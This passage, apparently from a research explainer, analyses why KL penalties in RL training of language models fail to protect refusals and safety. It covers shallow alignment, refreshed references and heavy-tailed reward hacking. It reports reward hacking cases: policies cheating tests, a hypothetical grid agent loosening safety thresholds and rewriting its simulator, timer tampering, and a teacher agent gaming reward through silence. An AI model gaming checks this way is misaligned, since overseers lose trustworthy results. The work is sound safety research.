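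Other developers keep the penalty because their rewards are less reliable or their runs are long. *AGPO* found that, even with a checker, performance without a penalty declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps, although β = 0 remained the best setting overall. None of these reasons concerns refusal. A developer who removes the penalty because mathematics scores improve hasn't shown that safety is unaffected.

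Most public information on this choice comes from open recipes. Little is publicly known about whether the developers of the leading closed models use a penalty in capability RL, how strong it is, or which checkpoint they use as the reference.

### Refreshed references

Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy lets a model keep improving when the penalty would otherwise hold it back, but it also weakens the anchor. Each round of training, if run to its optimum, multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β), apart from rescaling. If each round's result becomes the reference for the next, the total factor after n rounds is exp(nr/β). A single run with a coefficient of β/n gives the same factor, so ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.1.

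In the toy model with one mathematics problem and one harmful request, those ten rounds lower the refusal rate from 95% to 4.5%. In each round, the policy moves at most about 0.12 nats from that round's reference on the mathematics problem. A developer who looked only at the training log would see ten small changes and miss the drop in refusals.

Adding harmful requests to the training prompts wouldn't fully solve the problem. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so halving the length of a step quarters its divergence. Suppose a model starts by complying with 1% of harmful requests and ends by complying with 50%. Its divergence from the original reference is then 1.61 nats. If it makes the same change in ten steps of equal divergence, with the reference refreshed after each, each step adds about 0.01 nats, for a total of about 0.1. With a hundred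 steps, the total would be about 0.01. More frequent refreshing can make the total penalty arbitrarily small. The model would still need some pressure towards compliance, but very weak pressure would be enough.

Developers can refresh a reference without intending to, because each stage in a multi-stage RL pipeline often uses its own starting model as the reference. The *Rufus-Air* recipe, for example, has six RL stages before RLHF. If developers anchored each of these stages to its own starting model, they would refresh the reference five times, and the penalty in the last stage would measure distance from a model that five rounds of capability training had already changed. Keeping the original safety-trained checkpoint as the reference throughout avoids this but slows learning in the later stages. Developers who do refresh the reference can at least keep the original checkpoint and compare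 the new model's refusals with the original's after every round.

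## How can a harmful decision cost so little KL divergence?

KL divergence measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved, regardless of the consequences. Whether a response is harmful can depend on one token among thousands, such as the word that turns a refusal into an answer. Changing that token can add less divergence than a few dozen harmless wording changes.

### Splitting the divergence into tokens

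The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the prompt plus everything the model has written before that position, then

ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ ln[ π(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) ].

Now average both sides over the policy's responses. For any fixed s_t, the average of the term for position t is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

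KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ E[ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ],

where the sum runs over positions and E averages over the texts s_t that the policy itself produces. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which argues that a KL penalty does not fix a reward with heavy-tailed errors, defines the divergence in this form from the start.

Every token position has the same weight in the KL sum, whether the token is a comma or part of a command to delete a database. The sum is averaged over the policy's responses, so behaviour in rare situations contributes little. If a chance to do harm comes up in one response in a hundred, a change of behaviour there adds a hundredth as much to the average as it would if the chance came up in every response.

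Training code often applies the penalty token by token. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, the reward model scores only the end of a response, while the code subtracts β times the log ratio at every token. The first time a policy makes a harmful choice, training may not yet have changed the probability of that choice. If so, the log ratio and the penalty for that choice are both zero. The penalty becomes positive only when the policy is more likely than the reference to make the choice.

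### A one-in-10,000 decision

Suppose that at one point in a response of 10,000 tokens, the model could switch off a security check. The reference does so with probability 0.0001. If the policy does so with probability 0.01 and otherwise matches the reference, the divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats.

The harmful decision is now a hundred times as common. Making it certain would produce a KL divergence of ln(1/0.0001), or 9.21 nats. Averaged over 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.001 nats per token, about half the highest value that Latif and colleagues logged in their GRPO run. The table converts these divergences into reward, on a scale where solving the task earns 1.

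| Probability of the harmful decision | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.001 | Penalty at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.00004 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 3.91 | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.009 | 0.37 |

Under the closed-form optimum, the odds of the harmful decision rise by a factor of exp(gain/β), where the gain is how much the decision increases the chance of success. If switching off the check adds one percentage point, the factor at β = 0.001 is e^10, and the optimal policy switches it off 69% of the time. At β = 0.04 the factor is only 1.28, so the decision stays about as rare as before. The gain would have to reach 37 points before the optimal policy switched off the check more than half the time. A coefficient of 0.04 therefore protects against shortcuts that help a little, but not against those that determine whether the task succeeds.

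### The price of harmless changes

Suppose the reference model begins a reasoning step with "So" half the time and "Therefore" the other half, and the policy learns to write "So" 90% of the time. This change adds 0.37 nats of KL divergence. Twenty-five such changes in a response add 9.2 nats, as much as making the harmful decision certain when the reference model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000.

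Longer responses also increase KL divergence. If the reference model would stop at the end of a paragraph with probability 0.6 and the policy always continues, that choice adds ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. Ten extra paragraphs add about as much as the harmful decision. A reasoning model that learns to check its work will make many changes like these.

Measured divergences are often far larger than 9.2 nats. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts about ethics, toxicity and recent events. The divergence per response ranged from 8.5 nats for a GRPO-trained model on questions about recent events to 474 nats for an SFT-trained model on toxicity prompts. Ordinary instruction tuning had moved the pretrained model by 9 to 23 nats. A harmful decision that added 9.2 nats would be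 hard to detect in totals of this size.

Kini and colleagues use the chain rule to explain why reasoning models drift so far. The total divergence is the divergence of the reasoning plus the divergence of the answer given that reasoning, and the reasoning is long enough for small differences per token to add up. Some of this drift was harmful, since the models with the largest divergences also tended to lose the most on the trustworthiness tests. But the researchers call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal, and we can't tell from the total which tokens caused the harm.

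A target for total divergence has the same weakness as a penalty. A policy can make a harmful decision and still meet the target by making 25 fewer wording changes.

### Why refusal often depends on the first few tokens

The security check is an invented example, but refusal in real models has often depended on very few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has started to refuse will usually finish refusing, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of a response.

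The researchers also measured the divergence between safety-trained and pretrained models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

A shallow refusal lets a policy comply with harmful requests under a small KL penalty, because most of the divergence comes from the opening words and the harmful instructions that follow add very little. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With that model as the reference, a policy that always continued harmfully from those tokens could add as little as ln(1/0.421), or 0.87 nats, of KL divergence over the rest of the answer.

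Deeper safety training raises the KL divergence required for a harmful response, but not by much. After further training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, the same model produced harmful content from the five-token opening only 2.8% of the time. This fifteenfold reduction raises the minimum KL divergence required to continue the harmful response by only 2.7 nats, from 0.87 to 3.6.

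*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Once a response has begun as a refusal, even a pretrained model assigns high probability to the rest of it. The gradients at those later positions are therefore small, and training mostly changes the opening. The paper's proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured gave the next token a probability of roughly one half. They therefore treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

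Training can make refusal depend less on the first few tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between token positions 20 and 100, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to assess each request before answering. Its divergence from an unaligned version spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded, so the decisive token had moved to a later position. Yin and colleagues likewise found that some reasoning models lose their refusals in the last few tokens before the answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings.

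### Critical tokens in capability training

Success at mathematics also depends on a small number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR. On competition problems, the probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of token positions in a model trained with DAPO, which uses no KL penalty, and at more than 98% in a more tightly constrained GRPO model.

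The team then swapped tokens between the two models. The pretrained model solved about 8% of the AIME 2024 problems. Using the GRPO model's tokens at an average of 38 positions per response, where the two models differed most, raised accuracy to 25%, the same as the GRPO model's. Replacing about 29 of the GRPO model's tokens with the pretrained model's lowered its accuracy to 8%. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader.

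RLVR rarely made an almost impossible token likely. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's top choice was already among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with GRPO. This is mildly reassuring about harmful decisions that start with a probability of one in 10,000, although these tasks did not reward harmful decisions.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied what the penalty does at such points in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used RL to teach it eight-digit sums. The model typically failed at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy one more digit than it was used to. The pretrained model was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, and an error there made the answer wrong. With a standard KL penalty,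 the probability of the correct token kept falling back towards its original level.

Their remedy multiplies each token's log ratio by a weight based on the reference's certainty:

weight = [ (H_max − H) / H_max ]^k,

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and k is a tuning constant. (The paper calls the constant β.) The weight is close to 1 where the reference is certain and falls where it is unsure, so the policy can explore at the tokens that matter. The modified penalty clearly outperformed the standard one at k = 150, and worked over a wide range of values.

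The experiment was about exploration, but the same weights could be dangerous for refusals. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 150, and suppose the reference splits its probability between one refusing and one complying first token. If it refuses with probability 0.9999, the weight is 0.99 and the penalty is nearly intact. If the refusal probability is 0.99, the weight falls to 0.46, and at 0.95 it falls to 0.06. The penalty would almost vanish on borderline requests, where the reference's refusals are least secure. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the right value of k would differ in a large model, but any weight of this form weakens the penalty where the reference is uncertain.

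### When rarity protects

Making an action certain adds ln(1/p) to the KL divergence, where p is the action's probability under the reference. A well-trained reference will almost never do anything seriously harmful, so KL divergence does penalize such actions, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of their rarity.

| Probability under the reference | Cost of certainty (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.001 | Penalty at β = 0.04 |
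|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.014 | 0.55 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 0.028 | 1.11 |

At β = 0.04, the KL penalty for always taking the action exceeds the whole reward for success if the safety-trained model takes that action with probability below about one in 72 billion. At β = 0.001, the threshold is e^(−1000), which is too small to matter in practice.

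The reply fully holds only if the reference gives the action a probability of exactly zero, because the divergence is then infinite. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied the near-zero case in continuous control, where a reference with very little variance can make the divergence extremely large and cause numerical problems. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so the divergence is finite.

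Those probabilities may also be higher than a developer would like. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a reference that has learned to predict a trusted policy. Such a predictor tends to give a small probability to simple behaviours that the trusted policy would never choose, and an RL agent can exploit that small probability. The paper confirmed this using Mixtral-8x7B as the reference, and describes the results as bad but not catastrophic.

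When a harmful decision is rare, the low chance of sampling it gives more protection than the KL penalty does, because RL can only reinforce what the model samples. In a run that generates a million responses, a decision with a probability of one in 10,000 will appear about 100 times, but one with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly never appear.

### Heavier penalties on important tokens

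If most of the risk comes from changes to a few tokens, developers could penalise those changes more heavily. Qi and colleagues tested this in fine-tuning by strongly constraining the first five tokens of each response and weakly constraining the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after standard SFT. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with almost no loss of performance. Standard SFT on GSM8K mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. The constraint lowered it to 2.0%, but accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

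The method did worse in a later test. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples mixed in. After standard SFT, the model complied with 94.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The constraint on early tokens reduced this only to 80%, and it lowered mathematics accuracy from 81.7% to 56.0%, about the level before training.

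Wang and colleagues instead weighted the penalty by vocabulary. They chose the 50 tokens whose probabilities differed most between safety-trained and pretrained models on harmful prompts, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the probability of these tokens in the pretrained model cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had no such effect.

They then added the parts of their method one at a time, using a news classification task with 10% harmful data.

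| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful responses on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL over the 50 safety tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With more weight on the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With a corrected reference signal | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With the correction fading later in the response | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Token weights helped, but correcting the reference model's predictions produced the largest gain. The model's safety signal weakens when its context includes a harmful training answer, so the researchers mixed in the predictions it makes without the user's prompt. Most of the measured benefit may not carry over to capability RL, which normally has no harmful answers to correct for. When the news task contained no harmful data, 6.0% of responses were harmful with the full method, compared with 8.0% with standard SFT.

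*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also penalises important tokens more strictly, on the grounds that they offer the largest incentive to exploit the reward. Vassoyan and colleagues' exploration method does the opposite, and the two aims conflict whenever a token matters for both solving the task and safety. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) instead varies the penalty during training, raising it when a separate safety critic predicts harm. That test, like those by Qi and Wang, used supervised fine-tuning. A heavier weight on refusal tokens still acts only on the training prompts.

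### Ratio limits and separate budgets

Another option is to cap the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's probability at every token. With a cap of 100, a one-token decision could rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.01. This prevents a large change at one token that would barely affect an average. However, the policy can still make an unlikely decision certain if the decision is made in stages. Four steps that each have probability 0.1 under the reference have a combined probability of 0.0001, and the policy could make all four certain without exceeding a ratio of 10 at any token.

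Capping the probability ratio for whole responses would close that gap, since no outcome could then become more than, say, 10 times as likely as under the reference. But the same cap would apply to correct answers. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, the trained model could solve it at most 10% of the time, which would prevent much of the improvement that capability RL is meant to produce.

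A separate KL penalty for consequential actions would restrict learning less. Developers could list actions such as deleting files or sending money, and apply a higher coefficient to changes in how often the policy takes them. For the one-in-10,000 decision with a gain of 1, a coefficient of about 0.22 would keep the optimal policy's rate at 1%, while the coefficient for ordinary wording could stay at 0.001 or 0.04. Changes in style could then no longer hide a harmful decision in the total KL divergence. The list would be easier to write for tool calls than for harmful advice in ordinary prose, and the penalty would cover only the actions that developers thought to include.

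## Can a policy earn a high reward for the wrong reasons while staying close to the reference?

A policy can earn a high reward for the wrong reasons while staying close to the reference, because of a weakness in either the reward or the reference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the reward is occasionally enormous, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks to zero. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell point out that a reference trained only to imitate trusted people still gives some probability to actions those people would never take, and RL can make those actions more likely. Using only rewards of 0 or 1 prevents the first problem but not the second.

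### Light and heavy tails

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To make this precise, Kwa and colleagues split the reward that training maximises into two parts, U = V + X, where V is the true utility (what developers actually want) and X is the error in the reward. A response can have a high U because V is high or because X is high.

The effect of optimisation depends on how quickly high values become rare. The reward is heavy-tailed under the reference if

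e^(at) × P(U > t) → ∞ as t grows, for every a > 0.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are an example. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### How a rare outcome gets past the penalty

The theorem assumes only that the reward is determined by the finished text and is heavy-tailed under the reference, with a finite average. Then, for any reward target and any limit on divergence, however small, there is a policy that meets both.

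The proof shifts a little probability to responses with very high rewards, which are very rare under the reference policy. Suppose a response from the reference policy earns a reward greater than t with probability t⁻², for every t ≥ 1. The reference policy's average reward is then 2.

1. Take the responses that earn more than t = 10⁶. The reference produces one of these with probability 10⁻¹².
2. A policy that gave only these responses, in the reference's own proportions, would have a divergence of ln(10¹²), or 27.6 nats.
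3. Let the policy do this with probability 0.001 and copy the reference the rest of the time. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most 0.001 × 27.6, or about 0.028 nats.
4. Each of the rare responses earns more than a million, so the average reward rises by about 1,000 or more.

A more extreme mixture can lower the divergence and raise the average reward further. With t = 10¹² and a mixing probability of one in a million, the divergence is at most 0.00006 nats and the average reward rises by about a million or more. This is possible because the divergence needed to reach a reward of t grows with the logarithm of t, much more slowly than the reward.

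If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, no value of the KL coefficient β prevents a policy from earning a high reward for the wrong reasons while staying close to the reference. The closed-form optimum divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. For a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

A third premise is that the true utility, V, is light-tailed. If so, a policy whose divergence approaches zero has about the same utility as the reference, however high its reward. This result doesn't require error and utility to be independent.

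Light tails change the result because a larger gain in average reward then requires a larger divergence. The table shows the most that a policy can add to the average reward at a given divergence. The normal and exponential rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the limit for rewards between 0 and 1 comes from Pinsker's inequality.

| KL divergence (nats) | Reward between 0 and 1 | Normal | Exponential | Tail of t⁻² |
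|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.26 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.15 | no limit |
| 10 | 1 | 4.47 | 12.6 | no limit |

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* leaves open whether training reaches them. A response with probability 10⁻¹² is too rare for a training run to sample, so training cannot reinforce it.

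But a less extreme part of the tail would be enough. In the t⁻² example, the best of a million samples typically earns about 1,200. Suppose training makes responses worth more than 1,000 account for a tenth of the output. This adds at most 1.4 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.06 at β = 0.04, and raises the average reward by about 100 or more.

The original GRPO limits the size of the resulting update by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight responses gets an enormous reward, its score is about 2.6, however large the reward is. But the other seven all score about −0.4, so differences in quality among them barely affect the update.

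Capping the total divergence doesn't solve the problem either, because a cap limits how far light-tailed utility can improve but doesn't limit heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect a policy under a fixed cap to give up quality in exchange for more severe reward hacking.

### What reward models look like

Whether the theorem matters for RLHF depends on the tails of real reward models' score distributions, so Kwa and colleagues measured them for two models, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat.

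Pythia's rewards on random tokens and Starling's rewards on Llama's text looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were light-tailed. The Llama result is the most relevant because a language model is a more realistic reference than random text.

Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring ones they found were extremely unlikely under Llama and received only moderately high rewards. A policy that used the top sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward at a divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the proof requires an enormous gain at a small divergence.

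The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail. A reward model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. But they could still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach, which is what matters in practice.

### When error depends on quality

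Light tails alone don't explain how reward models behave. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found over-optimisation with small reward models, which shouldn't happen if the models' errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They suggest that the errors aren't independent, because whatever makes a reward model overrate a response may also make it worse.

This can happen without heavy tails. Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Nearly all of the very highest rewards then belong to mediocre responses with large errors. Selecting for ever higher rewards can't push the average utility above about 1, even though the error averages zero at every level of utility.

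In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analysed two cases in which the goal and the error are dependent. They modelled optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose measured score exceeds a threshold, with no KL penalty. When the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average value of the goal keeps rising with the threshold. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, so its average falls towards the minimum of zero instead of staying at its starting value, here 1, as in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. With one choice of parameters, the average is about 0.0001 at a threshold of 100.

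The third premise, that utility is light-tailed, is also open to dispute. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the argument, acknowledges that its argument guarantees nothing about utility when utility is heavy-tailed. A commenter on the post expected both utility and error to be extremely heavy-tailed, and argued that almost any outcome is possible if they aren't independent. That objection weakens the prediction that utility will stay flat, but it doesn't restore any of the protection the KL penalty was meant to provide.

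### Pass-or-fail checkers and open-ended scores

Most RLVR rewards are 0 or 1, so they have no tail and the theorem doesn't apply. A flawed checker can still reward bad behaviour, and it does the most harm on problems that the reference rarely solves honestly. Suppose the reference cheats the tests in one response out of 1,000. If it solves the problem honestly 20% of the time, the optimal policy at a small β keeps the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions and cheats in about 0.5% of responses. If it solves the problem honestly only once in 100,000 attempts, the optimal policy cheats 99% of the time. Both policies pass the checker every time, so the reward curve would look the same.

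In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that bounded rewards can also lead to disaster. In their model, the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and an agent with full knowledge of its environment maximises an imperfect proxy for that reward. They prove that avoiding catastrophe can require the proxy to contain an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The main proof makes the pessimistic assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and has a similar conclusion.

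Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its reward depends on outages and simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which lowers the number of outages, and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. They also find that KL regularisation can help. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some penalty strength beat the best policy chosen without any information. But this doesn't guarantee that the penalty will help with the particular proxy a developer has. Their reference is also a set of harmless, uninformed policies rather than a capable safety-trained model.

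Scores with no upper limit come closer to the premises of *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the reward for optimising a program is the old running time divided by the new one. Hardware limits the real speed-up, but a program that tampers with the timer can bring the measured time near zero and push the ratio into the billions. This would create the dangerous combination of light-tailed true utility and potentially heavy-tailed error.

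Trading profit also has a heavy tail, but if profit is the developers' true goal, then utility is heavy-tailed too. The reward can still grow without limit at almost no KL divergence, but the theorem no longer implies that utility will stay flat.

Developers can often change the scale of the score. In the t⁻² example, the logarithm of the reward has an exponential tail, so rewarding the logarithm of a speed-up would remove the heavy tail without changing how programs rank. Clipping the score at a maximum also removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous. Changing the scale also limits the incentive to tamper with the timer without removing it, because a program that does so still ranks above every program that doesn't on a logarithmic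 scale.

### A divergence that penalises rare, large changes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose changing the penalty instead. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = ln( Σ π_ref(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^α ) / (α − 1),

which approaches KL as α approaches 1. A higher order puts more weight on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the four-step example, the exact KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8.

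A limit on the Rényi divergence from the reference provably bounds the gain in reward when the tail of the reward distribution shrinks like exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. The guarantee doesn't extend to tails as heavy as t⁻².

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on scores from a small reward model. To give the rewards heavy tails, they raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. A stronger reward model that was not used in training scored the results. Under the KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

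A second test found a similar pattern with a policy trained to attack a reward model using nonsensical token sequences, so that the heavy tail came from the reward model's faults. This complicates the earlier finding that reward models look light-tailed, because scores can be light-tailed on ordinary text while training pushes the policy towards inputs where they aren't.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of the Rényi penalty. The coefficient was 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the added stability could come from a stronger penalty. The judges were reward models instead of people, and neither experiment tested refusals.

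### A reference that only imitates a trusted policy

So far we have assumed that the reference is trustworthy and the reward is flawed. Cohen and colleagues start from the fact that developers can rarely use the policy they trust as the reference. They might trust a group of careful people, for example, but the reference is a model that has learned to predict what those people do.

A policy can be close to the reference but far from the people the reference was trained to imitate. Suppose the reference takes an action 1% of the time that those people never take, but otherwise behaves as they do, and the policy is identical to the reference. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is zero. The divergence of the people from the reference is only about 0.01 nats, so by the usual standard the reference imitates them well, but the divergence of the policy from the people is infinite.

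A careful predictor has good reason to assign some probability to such actions, because people's past behaviour can't show exactly what they would do in a new situation. The theorem makes this precise for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages over every computer program that could describe the people's behaviour and gives simpler programs more weight.

1. For every program in the average there is a twin, which behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and then switches to pursuing the reward.
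2. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
3. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. The reference therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour as a whole at least that share of its probability. A policy that adopts it has a total divergence of at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

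With Δ = 20, the share is about one in a million, and the KL divergence totals at most 13.9 nats over the rest of the agent's existence. The total is bounded because, once the switch has happened, the reference predicts more of the same behaviour.

More training data barely helps. It rules out some of the simple events that could serve as a trigger, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result implies danger only if near-maximal reward is harmful, a claim they take from earlier work, and if the agent is capable enough to find a policy that achieves such reward.

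KL still does better than some alternatives. If developers limited the total variation distance instead, only the reward-maximising actions would become more likely, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor, which no real language model is. It also doesn't account for preference training, which directly lowers a safety-trained checkpoint's probability of giving bad responses. But preference training does this on particular examples, and the same uncertainty remains in situations unlike them, such as tool use for a model trained mainly on chat.

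### The silent teacher

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an RL agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model from 2023, generated the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. Each student reply earned the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive the reply was. The researchers built a hard limit into the teacher's policy, capping its total divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token episode.

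The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silent exchanges were short enough to fit many replies into one episode. Most of the KL divergence occurred in the first few turns. After a few empty lines, the reference also assigned a high probability to more of them, so continued silence added almost no divergence. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

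In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. A limit of 10 nats means, roughly, that the behaviour had at least a 1 in 22,000 chance of occurring under the reference. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference model of it.

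Lengthening the episodes while keeping the same total limit did not weaken the effect. Compared with shorter episodes, silence was about as frequent under a 10-nat limit and more frequent under a 20-nat limit, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the average divergence per token would see an improvement.

The experiment supports the claim that RL can push a predictive model into a simple, unlikely pattern for a small one-off KL penalty. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising plans are simple in general, and the reference model had no safety training. There were also only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little.

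A reader of a forum post about the paper suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. A summary can't add information to the full text, so its divergence is never larger. But a separate, higher coefficient on the summary could penalize a strange conversation heavily while penalizing unusual word choices only lightly. Neither the reader nor the researchers tested this.

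### A pessimistic reference that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns to it, rather than averaging over the hypotheses. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

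Suppose three hypotheses are still plausible, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Refuse | Comply | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A (0.7) | 98% | 2% | – |
| Hypothesis B (0.2) | 90% | 10% | – |
| Hypothesis C (0.1) | 60% | 40% | – |
| Ordinary average | 92.6% | 7.4% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 2% | 38% |

If hypothesis A is true, the ordinary average makes complying almost four times as likely as it should be. The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the true hypothesis does, as long as that hypothesis is in its set. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the trusted people, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from them. If the people would never take an action, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator can take it.

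The guarantee depends on the threshold for counting a hypothesis as plausible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* recommends setting it a few orders of magnitude below the initial weight of the true hypothesis. Nobody knows that weight, so developers would have to estimate it. If they set the threshold too high, the true hypothesis may be excluded, in which case the guarantee fails. A lower threshold keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

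Requests become rarer over time because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But their probability could still fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would give about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

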